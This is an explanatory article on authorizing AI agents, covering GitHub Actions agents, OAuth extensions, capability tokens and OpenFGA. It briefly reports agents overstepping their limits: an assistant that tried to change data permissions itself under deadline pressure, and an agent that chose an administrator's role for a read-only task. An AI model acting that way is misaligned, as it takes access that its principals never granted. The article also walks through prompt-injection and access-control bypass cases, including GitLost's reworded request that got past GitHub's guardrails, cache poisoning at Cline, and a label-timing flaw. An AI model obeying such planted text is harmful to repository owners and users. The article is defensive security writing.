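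Zhou and Zhang note that the signed records support a decision about authorization, while the services behind the tools have to enforce the limits. The definition of `find_invoice` might declare that the tool needs permission to read invoices. If the client only displays that declaration, the declaration is just a more trustworthy label. If the accounting service issues the tool a read-only credential, the change to "in collection" fails even though the company's developer forgot about it.

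## Issue labels and account names that start agents on GitHub

In most of the cases so far, a person started the agent. On GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, a project can start an agent automatically, and a stranger may trigger it.

GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, runs workflows, which are files in a project that list jobs and the events that start them. An event might be someone opening an issue (a thread for a bug report or request), labeling it, assigning it to a person, or mentioning an agent's name in a comment. Projects use these workflows to have agents sort new issues, answer questions and write fixes.

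### What the agent holds when it starts

GitHub gives each job a temporary token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and the workflow can add secrets, such as an API key. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads), describes agents that hold this token, run shell commands and post public comments while reading text from strangers.

The permissions listed in a workflow file may not show everything an agent can do. Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code inside GitHub Actions, has a default workflow that lets the job read code, issues and pull requests but not change them. The workflow also lets the job request a signed statement of its identity. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains that Anthropic's server exchanges this statement for a separate token, which by default can write code, issues and even workflow files.

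Because that token is so powerful, the action normally starts only for users with write access to the project. In January 2026, RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that the access check passed any account whose name ended in `[bot]`, which marks an app's account, without looking up its permissions.

This was unsafe because anyone can create an app, and an app can open an issue in a public project even if nobody has installed it there. The account's name correctly identified it as an app but didn't show that the project trusted it. Anthropic fixed the bypass four days after RyotaK's report by requiring a human account, which then has to pass the permission check.

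### An issue agent that anyone could start

Cline, which makes an open-source programming agent, added a workflow on 21 December 2025 in which Claude sorted new issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the workflow let any GitHub user start the agent and gave the agent a shell. The configuration line `allowed_non_write_users: "*"` explicitly granted everyone with an account permission to start the agent, so this permission wasn't inferred from a name.

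Anthropic warned in its documentation that this setting was a significant security risk and advised using it only with very limited permissions. But Anthropic's own example workflow for labelling issues also used the setting, and RyotaK found that many projects had inherited the problem.

Cline had limited the job's `GITHUB_TOKEN` to reading code and editing issues, so it couldn't push changes. The weakness was the cache, where GitHub Actions keeps files to speed up later jobs. The issue workflow shared a cache with the nightly workflow, which published Cline's test versions and held the publishing tokens. An attacker who controlled the issue agent could plant files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal the tokens.

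In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) found that the nightly tokens could also publish production versions. The two extension marketplaces Cline used tie a token to a publisher, while npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, ties it to a package. Cline used the same publisher and package for nightly and production releases. Cline later told Khan that production releases had required a maintainer's approval, but an attacker with a nightly token could bypass the workflow that required this approval by publishing directly.

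Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and got no answer, so he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Two days later it told Khan that all the old tokens were invalid. On 17 February someone used the npm token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, with an added script that installed OpenClaw, another open-source project.

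The release was available for about eight hours. StepSecurity, a security company, estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline found no malicious code in the package, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole users' passwords.

Rizwan presents the issue agent as the source of the theft. Khan found signs of a tampered cache in nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February, but he says only that the issue workflow is the most obvious way in.

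Cline removed the issue agent and stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system in which the publishing workflow proves its identity for each release. After replacing a credential, it now tests that the old one has stopped working. Khan also recommended publishing nightly versions as a separate package with its own token, which would have prevented anyone who stole the nightly token from using it to publish to production users.

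### A label stays while the content changes

A project can require a maintainer's approval before an agent works on an outsider's contribution, which Cline did not do. Labels are a convenient way to give that approval because a maintainer can add one with a couple of clicks.

Suppose a contributor opens a pull request containing commit A (a commit is a saved version of the code). A maintainer reads it and adds the label `safe-for-agent`. The contributor then pushes commit B. If the workflow checks for the label and fetches the newest version, the agent works on B, which nobody has reviewed. The contributor could push B seconds later, while the job waits to start, or weeks later, if the label is still there and each push starts a new run.

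Approving one exact commit fixes this problem. Git identifies every commit by a hash. The maintainer's approval would record A's hash, and the workflow would fetch that commit instead of the newest one. B has a different hash, so it would need its own approval.

The approval should name the commit the maintainer had on screen. If the workflow instead records whichever commit is newest when the maintainer adds the label, a contributor can push B while the maintainer is still reading A, and the approval will name B.

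Issues don't have commits, and people can edit them or add comments at any time. RyotaK showed that someone able to edit issues could change a trusted user's request before the agent read it. Anthropic responded by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the event that started the run.

Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* reported a fault in August 2026 that let another user move the cutoff. The action checked the permissions of the person who had originally added the label, but it took the cutoff time from the newest event in the issue's history with the same label name, whoever had caused it.

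In Jha's test, a maintainer added the label at 10:01. A collaborator with GitHub's triage role, which allows managing labels but not writing code, posted a comment at 10:02, then removed the label and added it again at 10:03. The action used 10:03 as its cutoff, so it included the comment in the maintainer's run. The agent copied a value from the comment into a file and pushed the file to the project, although the collaborator had no permission to push code.

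Jha got the same result three times. The comment stayed out when the later label had a different name, or when the test required both label events to come from the same person. These tests used a local project and artificial credentials, so they establish the fault but aren't evidence that anyone exploited it. An attacker would also need the triage role, good timing and a task that used the comment. Anthropic rated the flaw high severity, and no fix had been confirmed by 24 August.

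Jha recommends carrying the identity of the original event throughout the run. Matching the person helps but isn't enough, because a maintainer who reapplied the label to start a second run could accidentally move the cutoff for the first.

Even a fixed version can contain text that the maintainer didn't see. Microsoft (2026) observed attacks in public projects that hid instructions in HTML comments. GitHub doesn't show these on the rendered page, but an agent that reads the raw text receives them. A maintainer therefore needs to review the raw text that the agent will get.

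### A private file in a public comment

In July 2026 the security company Noma published a demonstration called GitLost, in which an agent disclosed the contents of a private repository. The agent ran in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a preview product that lets teams write an agent's instructions in ordinary language. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow then read the issue's title and body and posted a reply.

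The workflow's declared permissions were read-only, but according to mcp.directory's *GitLost*, a separate, broader token gave it access to a private repository. Noma's researchers asked for a file from that repository in a public issue. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub's guardrails blocked one version of the request but not a slightly reworded one.

The attack works only if a person or some other automation assigns the issue after the attacker opens it, although Noma said that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait. In the GitLost demonstration, the researchers assigned the issue themselves. They also used their own repositories, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), so the demonstration isn't evidence that any organization lost data.

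Several developers objected that GitHub wasn't at fault because the researchers had created the broad token and given it to the agent. They have a point about this configuration, and GitHub does advise customers to limit such access. But the agent was still a confused deputy, because it used its owner's permission to read a private file for someone who might have had no permission at all. The same thing could happen at other organizations that give broad tokens to agents that answer public issues, but there seems to be no count of them. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation and that GitHub hadn't added it.

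### Permissions, tokens and separate writers

GitHub offers more explicit controls than a label or an account name. A workflow can declare what each job's built-in token may do:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: write
```

With these lines, the job can read the project's code and edit its issues, but can't push code. The declaration doesn't limit any other token the workflow supplies. Agentic Workflows used to need a personal access token stored by the customer. Since June they can run on the built-in token instead (GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026), which leaves one fewer long-lived credential to steal.

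By default, GitHub's tools for Agentic Workflows can read the current repository and public ones. To read other private repositories, they need a separate token, which the customer can restrict to selected repositories. The `allowed-repos` setting can narrow access further, for example to the current repository, but if nobody sets it, the agent can read everything its token covers. The tools automatically use a token stored under the name `GH_AW_GITHUB_MCP_SERVER_TOKEN`, so a reviewer who reads only the workflow file could miss that the agent has it.

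In Agentic Workflows, the agent also proposes each comment or pull request, and a separate job creates it if the workflow allows that kind of write. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes further isolation, including running the agent in a container with restricted internet access.

The three controls would have had quite different effects on the cases above.

| Control | Cline's issue agent | Noma's private file | Jha's late comment |
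|---|---|---|---|
| Job's built-in token can't write code | Already in place; blocked pushes but not the cache attack | Already in place; a separate token reached the file | Would block the push, provided no other token allowed it |
| Token limited to the current repository | Wouldn't help, since the cache was in the same repository | Would block the read | Wouldn't help, since everything was in one repository |
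| Separate job for allowed writes | Wouldn't help if the agent kept a shell with access to the cache | Would post the comment, because comments were allowed | Could open a pull request for review instead of pushing |

Cline's simplest protection would have been to give the issue agent no shell. The agent needed only a few narrow tools to sort issues, since that requires just reading them and adding labels. In Noma's workflow, a maintainer could have reviewed each comment before the separate job posted it, but the project would then have lost much of the benefit of automatic replies.

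Administrators can also limit who starts workflows. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* describes policies, still in public preview, that specify which accounts and events can start them. A policy that excluded strangers would have kept them from starting Cline's agent, but then the agent would not have sorted their bug reports.

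### Labels that decide what an agent may read

Agentic Workflows now filters what an agent reads by label and author status, a feature called integrity filtering. When the agent requests issues or comments through GitHub's tools, a gateway outside the model removes any item below a minimum trust level. A workflow can set this minimum to any of four levels that GitHub defines.

| Minimum level | What the agent can read |
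|---|---|
| `merged` | Changes that the project has accepted into its main branch |
| `approved` | Also content from owners, members, collaborators and trusted bots |
| `unapproved` | Also content from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| `none` | Also content from people with no history in the project |

The default minimum is `approved` in public repositories. Private repositories have no default minimum, and GitHub treats everything in them as approved.

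A workflow can list labels that raise an outsider's issue to `approved`, and others that lower any item to `none`. If an issue has both, the lowering label takes precedence. A ban on a particular author overrides every label.

The filter can only reduce what the agent's token lets it read, so an incorrect author status can't give the agent access to another repository. But a mistaken approval label can still let hostile text through. GitHub's rule checks whether the issue has the label and doesn't record which version of the text was approved, so an issue would apparently stay approved even if its author edited it afterward.

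It also matters who adds the label. GitHub also allows approval by emoji reaction, which counts only if the person reacting is trusted enough. The label rule has no such condition, and collaborators with the triage role can manage labels. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives `triaged` as an example of an approval label. If a project has an agent that sorts issues and adds that label, the agent could approve a stranger's text for a second agent without anyone reading it.

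The default filter would withhold a stranger's issue from an agent like Noma's when the agent requested it through GitHub's tools. It would have done little to protect Cline, whose workflow copied the issue's title directly into the prompt. An agent that sorts public issues also has to read what strangers write. GitHub suggests the `unapproved` setting for this work, but that setting would hide bug reports written by people new to the project.

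GitHub Next acknowledges that filtering by author can't prevent leaks between repositories, because the system tracks where private data came from but doesn't yet block it from going elsewhere. An agent with a broad token could still copy a private file into a public comment after a trusted colleague asked a careless question. If the token covered only the public repository, the agent couldn't read the file.

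## OAuth grants that name the resource

GitHub lets its customers restrict a token to one repository. At many other services, a program acts for a user through OAuth, and extensions to OAuth can narrow a grant further, to one action on one object.

In an ordinary OAuth exchange, a program sends the user to a sign-in page that lists the access the program is requesting. If the user agrees, an authorization server issues the program an access token without revealing the user's password. The program attaches the token to its requests, and the service carries them out on the user's behalf.

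Programs usually request access with scopes, short strings that each service defines. Suppose a cloud service has a scope called `volumes:write`, and Dana, who has 40 volumes, asks an agent to restart a staging volume, `v-123`. The agent needs `volumes:write`, but that scope covers every volume Dana can change, so its token also lets it restart or delete the other 39.

Four extensions can narrow this grant. Each is an RFC, a document in the numbered series that contains most internet standards.

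### Where the token works

*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707, by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) lets the agent's software name the service where it will use the token, for example `https://api.cloud.example/volumes`. It recommends that the authorization server then mark that service as the token's audience. Other services should refuse the token, so a dishonest service that receives it can't use it elsewhere.

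The address normally identifies a whole API. Campbell and colleagues advise programs to give the API's base address unless they have a reason not to. A program could try giving the address of a single volume, but the authorization server may substitute a more general one. The standard response doesn't confirm which service the token is for. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness, Hanson and Skokan, 2026) proposes adding that confirmation.

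Naming several services in one request can also widen a grant, because every scope requested applies at every service named. An agent that needs to read volumes and write domain settings would request `read` and `write` at both services, and the token would also let it write to volumes.

With one service named, Dana's token no longer works at her company's mail service. It still works on all 40 volumes.

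### Which action, on which volume

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, treats scopes as enough for a request to read someone's profile, but not for one to pay 45 euros to a particular merchant. It lets a program describe the permission it wants in a list of entries in JSON, a text format with named fields. Common fields include `actions` for what the program wants to do and `identifier` for a specific resource. A service can define more fields of its own.

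An authorization server must reject an entry that contains an unknown field or lacks a required one. If a developer misspells `environment`, the request fails instead of producing a grant for every environment. This is safer than what happens when someone misspells a tag that a deny rule depends on.

An entry can still permit more than its author meant because its common fields, like scopes, apply in every combination. Lodderstedt and colleagues give the example of a program that needs to read contacts and change photos. If it puts both actions and both kinds of data in one entry, it can also change the contacts. Two separate entries avoid this.

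The program doesn't have to know the resource's identifier. In another of their examples, a program asks to read a medical record without giving its number, and the user picks the record when approving the request. The authorization server then adds the number to the grant. An agent told to "delete the old test database" could likewise ask for permission to delete one database. The developer would choose `orders-test-2024` from a list, so the choice of database wouldn't depend on the model's guess about the name.

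### Who is acting, and with which key

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, lets software exchange one token for another that records both the user and the agent. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If an agent impersonates its user, Dana, the service can't tell the agent from Dana. With delegation, the token lists Dana as its subject and the agent in a separate `act` field, so the service can let Dana delete a volume and refuse the same request from her agent.

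The `act` field can also list earlier agents in a chain, but the standard forbids services from using them in access decisions. In Surapani and colleagues' invoice example, the token could show the payment service that an inbox agent had passed the request along, but the service couldn't refuse payment for that reason. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard also lacks common rules for preserving and checking such a chain, and proposes some.

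An ordinary OAuth token works for anyone who has a copy, as Railway's account-wide token did for the agent at PocketOS. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, RFC 9449) describes how to tie a token to a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's software signs a new proof for each request with its private key, and the service checks the proof against the public key recorded for the token. Someone who copies only the token can't use it.

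Binding a token to a private key doesn't help if the thief can also use the key. Fett and colleagues exclude attacks by hostile code running inside the program that holds the key. An agent with a shell might find a key file as easily as it finds a token, so the key needs to be somewhere the agent can't read, such as a separate process or a hardware module. The proof signed with the key covers only the request's address and method (such as GET or POST), the time and the token. It helps establish who sent the request, but it doesn't cover the command in the request's body, so it doesn't limit what the request does.

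### The finished grant

With all four extensions, Dana's permission to restart volume `v-123` in staging, once, within ten minutes, could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.cloud.example",
  "aud": "https://api.cloud.example/volumes",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-7" },
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367800,
  "jti": "grant-5501",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-agent-7-key" },
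  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "volume_operation",
    "actions": ["restart"],
    "identifier": "v-123",
    "environment": "staging",
    "max_uses": 1
  }]
}
```

The first four lines identify the authorization server, the service, the user and the agent. The two long numbers are the grant's start and end times in seconds, 600 seconds apart. `jti` is the token's identifier, and `cnf` holds a fingerprint of the agent's public key. The cloud service had to define `environment` and `max_uses` itself, because RFC 9396 has no common field for either.

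Suppose the agent gets the ID wrong and asks the service to restart `v-900`, a production volume. The service compares the request with the grant.

| Check | Grant | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Volumes API | Volumes API | Passes |
| Time | 10:00 to 10:10 | 10:04 | Passes |
| Agent and key | `agent-7` and its key | `agent-7` and its key | Passes |
| Action | Restart | Restart | Passes |
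| Volume | `v-123` | `v-900` | Fails |
| Environment | Staging | Production | Fails |

A service that made only the first four checks would restart the production volume, although the token names a different one. RFC 9396 requires the authorization server to make the details available to the service, either in the token or when the service looks up the token. The service's developers still have to write the code that compares those details with each request.

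The service also has to look up the volume's environment in its own records, since an agent could write "staging" in any request. If someone moved `v-123` to production after Dana approved the restart, only the environment check would fail. If one ID referred to a copy of the volume in each environment, as may have been the case at PocketOS, the service would have to limit the restart to the staging copy.

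To enforce the single use, the service records `grant-5501` when it accepts the restart and refuses to carry out another under the same grant. But the reply may get lost, and the agent will reasonably try again. For a similar single-use grant, *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a Biometric Update article by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, recommends that the service return the original result without doing the work again if the same caller repeats an identical request.

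Vuppala's team tested an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to change the permissions directly. In the design Vuppala now recommends, the assistant can check access but not change it. A separate service makes the change after a person approves it. That service takes the account and the dashboard from the approved record, never from the assistant's output.

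According to Vuppala, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed the same division in its design tenets for managing agents' identities, with one component deciding what to attempt and another deciding what the agent may do. The tenets are only a proposal, and this principle is too general to establish whether a service must check a volume's ID.

### What MCP requires

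The Model Context Protocol (MCP) includes only the first of these four extensions in its list of standards. Its *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, requires an agent's software to name the MCP server whenever it requests a token. The server must reject tokens meant for any other recipient, and it must not forward the token it receives to another service.

den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* illustrates the danger with a customer who searches for an MCP server to manage travel plans and finds one that only looks legitimate. If the customer's software gave that server a token that also worked at a real travel service, the server's owner could use it there. A token marked for the false server would be useless at the real one.

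These rules apply only where a server uses MCP's authorization, which is optional. Servers that run as local programs on the user's computer should instead take their credentials from sources such as environment variables, and an account-wide token stored there still gives access to the whole account. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, reports that even where the rules apply, developers still commonly leave the server's name out of token requests and skip the check on the token's audience.

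MCP describes permissions with scopes such as `files:write`. A server may choose the required scopes based on the details of a request, so it could define a scope for `v-123` alone, though only as its own convention. When a token lacks a required scope, the server refuses the request and lists the scopes required. The agent's software should then request a new token that includes both the old scopes and the new ones. An agent that reads volumes, then restarts one, then deletes one therefore ends up with a token for all three actions. The user doesn't have to approve the same access twice, but permissions build up over a session instead of expiring after each use.

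An MCP server may also call another service with its own credential. For instance, Dana's agent might have a narrow token for an MCP server that uses an administrator's token to control her cloud account. The cloud service never receives Dana's grant, so the MCP server itself has to check the volume and the environment. If it doesn't, it can become a confused deputy, using the administrator's token for actions that Dana's grant doesn't allow.

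It's unclear how many services accept the detailed requests defined in RFC 9396. The standard draws on open banking and electronic signing, where people expect to approve each payment or document individually. According to *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), one obstacle to wider use is that the standard gives programs no way to look up how to build a valid request for a particular service, so developers have to agree on the format beforehand. A bank and a payment company can do that, but an agent can't when it connects to an unfamiliar server. Zehavi proposes that services publish their formats and return an error that helps the program supply missing details.

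### Permissions that no agent may have

Microsoft has responded to broad permissions by denying agents the most powerful ones. Its Entra Agent ID gives agents their own identities, separate from users and ordinary applications. Even an administrator cannot give such an identity the Global Administrator role or `User.ReadWrite.All`, which allows full control of every user account.

A list of forbidden permissions needs no new token format, and it still works when an administrator is careless. It could stop a mistake like the one Anthropic's agent made when it chose an administrator's role for a read-only task.

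However, the list can't limit a permission to what a task needs. An agent that needs one message from Dana's mailbox can request `Mail.Read`, which covers the rest of her mail too. Microsoft says agents can hold only lower-privileged roles, but the roles it allows include Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which manage a company's mail and shared documents. An agent with either role could do a lot of damage without any of the forbidden permissions.

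Microsoft recommends a much narrower grant for resources in Azure, its cloud service. If an agent needs to read one key vault, a store for passwords and keys, the administrator gives it a reader's role on that vault alone. This binds the grant to a resource without RFC 9396, because Azure stores it as a role assignment and the token doesn't have to name the vault. The two methods work well together, since the list catches the most dangerous mistakes while the roles limit an agent's everyday access.

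### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Passing on a grant in a narrower form is called attenuation. In OAuth, an agent that wants to give a second agent less access than its own must normally ask the authorization server for another token. Other token formats let the holder add limits without contacting the issuer.

Google researchers introduced one such format, Macaroons, in 2014. The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and computes a signature for the token with HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short code. Each added limit produces a new signature, with the previous one as its key:

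*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, token ID)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "volume = v-123")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "action = restart")

The holder passes on the limits and *s*₂, but not the earlier signatures. The service knows *K*, so it can repeat the calculation and check the result. The second agent can add another limit in the same way, but it can't remove one, because it can't work out *s*₁ from *s*₂.

Checking a Macaroon this way requires the secret key, so any service that can check one can also create new ones. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token with the public key without being able to issue one. This makes Biscuit better suited to a grant that several companies have to check.

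Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, apply attenuation to agents that book a holiday. The delegation has two steps:

1. A user signs a token for Atlas, an agent that coordinates a trip for two from Los Angeles to Paris. The token has a budget of $5,000 and lets Atlas delegate parts of the task.
2. Atlas signs a token for Skyway, a flight-booking agent. It allows Skyway to search for flights and hold seats worth up to $1,500.

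When Skyway asks an airline to hold seats, the airline can check both signatures, confirm that the second grant is no wider than the first, and ask Skyway to prove its identity. If hostile text on a web page leads Skyway to try to hold a $4,000 ticket, the airline refuses. Skyway can't pay for anything until the user approves the whole plan and Atlas replaces the tokens for holding seats and rooms with tokens for paying.

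Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that whether one grant is narrower than another depends on what the fields mean. $1,500 is less than $5,000, but whether `write` includes `read` depends on the service. Lodderstedt and colleagues found the same problem in RFC 9396, which has no standard method for comparing two grants.

Attenuation also doesn't limit total spending across tokens. Atlas has four agents, for flights, hotels, restaurants and local transport. If it gives each of them a $1,500 budget, every token is narrower than the user's, but together they allow $6,000 of spending. The airline receives only Skyway's chain, so it can't see the other budgets. Atlas would have to keep a running total, or the user could send every payment through one service that does. A one-use limit needs a similar shared record if Atlas can pass the token to several agents.

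### The price of small grants

Dana can easily approve one restart, but if she asks the agent to tidy up all 40 volumes, she has to answer 40 prompts or read one page with 40 entries. Like Anthropic's testers, she may become less careful as she goes, so the later approvals might add little protection. The grants would still stop the agent from acting on volumes she hadn't approved.

A company can reduce the number of prompts by letting the authorization server issue routine grants under a policy. For example, the server could approve restarts in staging automatically and ask Dana only about production. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe a case inspired by Norway's health system, in which the server approves a therapist's access to a patient's record under its policies. Microsoft lets an administrator approve permissions once for a blueprint, and every agent created from it inherits them.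 This reduces prompts further, but the approval no longer concerns a particular task.

A small grant may also leave out a step the agent needs. If the agent finds that it has to stop a database before it can restart `v-123`, Dana's grant doesn't cover that. Ibrahim and Li (2026) object in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents are fixed once the authorization server issues it, while agents come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. Asking Dana for another grant is useful when the action is risky, because Dana may know that other people are using the database. For harmless steps, it only causes delay and may lead Dana to go back to granting `volumes:write`.

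Some older services offer only broad scopes and can't enforce a grant for one volume without changes. Until they change, a company can put a gateway in front of the service, like the small program that could have held PocketOS's token. The gateway checks each request against the narrow grant and forwards only those that match. The company has to do this work for each service and make sure the agent can't bypass the gateway.

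Revoking a grant is difficult if a service checks tokens without contacting anyone. If Dana revokes hers, the service will continue to accept her token until it expires. If she does so at a random moment, a ten-minute token will remain valid for another five minutes on average, and an eight-hour token for another four hours. Under RFC 8693, revoking a token also doesn't generally revoke the tokens derived from it through exchange.

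Subramanian and Sengupta would have services check with a central endpoint that a token is still valid, and they accept the added delay in most cases. If services have to contact a central system on every request anyway, a company could also store the grants there and change them without issuing new tokens.

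## OpenFGA: task grants stored as relations

OpenFGA is an open-source program that stores grants centrally, and other software queries it before each action. Auth0, a company best known for sign-in software, sells a hosted version.

### Permission as a path

OpenFGA uses relationship-based access control, which derives permissions from stored statements that each name an actor, an object and the relation between them. To check a permission, OpenFGA searches for a path of statements from the actor to the object.

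Suppose the store holds two statements:

| Actor | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| `agent:7` | `member` | `project:orders` |
| Members of `project:orders` | `can_restart` | `database:orders-test` |

The check returns true because one statement makes agent 7 a member of the project and another lets the project's members restart the database. No statement links agent 7 to the database directly, so if an administrator deletes either of those two, the check returns false.

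OpenFGA's design comes from Zanzibar, the system that stores permissions for Google Drive, YouTube and other Google services. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, define a check roughly as follows. For an actor *u*, a relation *r* and an object *o*, check(*u*, *r*, *o*) is true if the store holds:

- the statement (*u*, *r*, *o*), or
- a statement (*S*, *r*, *o*) about a set *S*, such as a project's members, and another check finds *u* in *S*.

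Sets can contain other sets, so a search may pass through several groups.

Relations save about as much work as tags because each resource and each agent needs only one statement linking it to a project. An agent that works on two projects needs a second `member` statement, whereas an AWS tag can hold only one value.

Like tags, stored statements always give the same answer to the same request, but a language model judging requests doesn't always do so. AuthZed's *Agent authorization* describes asking a model twice whether an executive assistant could buy a flight to Las Vegas. The first run returned "access denied" and the second "access granted". This is only one pair of runs, AuthZed concedes that the policy was vague, and the company sells SpiceDB, a rival to OpenFGA.

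### One task from start to finish

Suppose Dana asks `agent:1` to post a release notice in one Slack channel. The model below combines several examples from OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents*. That guide shows the time limit and the link to an agent separately, and only for whole tools.

```
model
  schema 1.1

type tool
  relations
    define can_call: [task with time_limit]

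type tool_resource
  relations
    define tool: [tool]
    define calling_agent: [agent]
    define granted: [task with time_limit] or can_call from tool
    define can_call: granted and assigned_task from calling_agent

type agent
  relations
    define assigned_task: [task]

type task

condition time_limit(now: timestamp, start_time: timestamp, time_allowed: duration) {
  now < start_time + time_allowed
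}
```

A `tool` is something an agent can do, such as sending a Slack message, and a `tool_resource` is one target of that tool, such as a channel. The last line under `tool_resource` allows a call only if the task has a grant and the caller is the agent assigned to that task.

1. The agent starts with no permissions, so any check returns false.
2. At 10:00, Dana's application creates `task:2` and stores two statements. One assigns the task to `agent:1`, and the other lets the task post in channel `XGA14FG` for ten minutes.
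3. The agent tries to post a message. A gateway, which holds the Slack credential, intercepts the call and asks OpenFGA whether `task:2` can post in that channel.
4. The gateway sends the message only if the check returns true.
5. When the task ends, the application deletes both statements.

At 10:04 the agent posts the notice in the right channel. It then tries to post it in `XGB31QT`, the channel for all staff.

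| Check at 10:04 | `XGA14FG` (release channel) | `XGB31QT` (all staff) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task have a grant for this channel? | Yes, until 10:10 | No |
| Does it have a grant for the whole posting tool? | No | No |
| Is `agent:1` assigned to the task? | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Allowed | Refused |

OpenFGA would also refuse a call from `agent:2` under this task, or a call from `agent:1` at 10:11. The time limit is a useful backup for the last step, deleting the grant. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* warns that a grant outlives its task if the application's request to delete it fails. Here, the leftover grant would stop working at 10:10.

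Slack would accept a post in either channel if the gateway's credential covers both, so the agent must not have access to that credential. It also must not be able to write statements to the store, because it could then give itself any permission.

The gateway also has to supply some of the facts in each check, including the time, the agent making the call and the tool the channel belongs to. If the gateway took the agent's identity from the model's output, a hostile message could lead `agent:2` to claim to be `agent:1`. OpenFGA can also limit the number of calls, but it only compares the limit with a count that the gateway keeps and sends. For a grant that allows one post, the gateway has to make sure that two simultaneous calls aren't both checked against a count of zero.

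Auth0's version of the model checks whether the agent can call a tool, without specifying the task. Suppose one agent is scheduling a meeting for Dana and posting a Slack message for a colleague. While both tasks are open, this check would let the agent use Slack during Dana's task too, so hostile instructions in a calendar entry could make it send messages she never asked for. The check in OpenFGA's guide specifies the task, so the agent could use Slack only for the colleague's task.

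### Explicit grants that cover too much

In OpenFGA's model, a grant on a tool covers all of that tool's targets. If Dana's application had given `task:2` permission to use `slack_send_message` as a whole, the agent could have posted to all staff, and the check would have correctly returned true. In a company with 200 channels, that grant would cover all 200, plus any channel created during the task.

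A grant can also cover too many tasks. When a user answers a permission prompt, OpenFGA's guide suggests storing "allow this for this session" as a grant to every task in the session, and "always allow this" as a grant to every task the agent ever runs. If Dana chooses "always" because she is tired of prompts, her agent can send Slack messages next month during a task unrelated to Slack.

These grants are explicit because they name the actor, the action and the tool, and someone with authority approved them, but they are still nearly as broad as an OAuth scope. Broad grants are sometimes reasonable, for example to let every task list the channels, but an administrator reviewing the store needs to know what each grant allows. That depends on the rules in the authorization model as well as the stored relations. Changing one rule can widen thousands of existing grants without changing the stored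 relations, so permission to edit the model needs as much protection as permission to write grants.

### A central store or a token

A token could contain the whole grant that permits Dana to restart a volume. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) distinguishes such self-contained tokens from tokens that only point to a record on the authorization server. Because a service has to look up that record on each request, the second kind has much the same strengths and weaknesses as OpenFGA's store.

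| | Central store | Self-contained token |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Takes effect at the next check that reads current data | Takes effect when the token expires, unless services share a list of revoked tokens |
| Delay | Adds a query to each action | Needs no query |
| Outage | Checks fail, so actions have to stop | Services can still accept existing tokens |
| Audit | Can list everyone who has access now | Can carry the chain of people and agents behind a request |

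The delay matters less for an agent than for a web page. At Google's busiest times, half of Zanzibar's ordinary checks took about 3 milliseconds or less and 99% took 20 or less, according to Pang and colleagues. Slides for the MCP Dev Summit talk *Allowed to is Not Enough* (2026) give a time of about 9 milliseconds for an OpenFGA check, but not how the speaker measured it. At that speed, an agent that made 200 calls would spend 1.8 seconds in total on checks, and a language model can easily take longer than that to choose a single step.

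Outages are a stronger argument for tokens. Zanzibar answered more than 99.999% of valid requests in time over three years, with less than two minutes of global downtime a quarter, but Google runs it on more than 10,000 servers. OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?* explains that OpenFGA copies the way Zanzibar represents permissions but runs on a company's ordinary database instead of Zanzibar's worldwide one. If that database were available 99.9% of the time, agents would have to stop for about two hours and ten minutes each quarter. A company could let them continue during an outage, but then an attacker could disable the permission checks by overloading the database.

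A central store makes it easier to see who has access. Zanzibar can list everyone with a given permission on an object, including those who have it through a group, and keeps a history of changes to permissions. OpenFGA offers similar functions. With self-contained tokens, a company would have to collect records of every unexpired token from every server that issues them.

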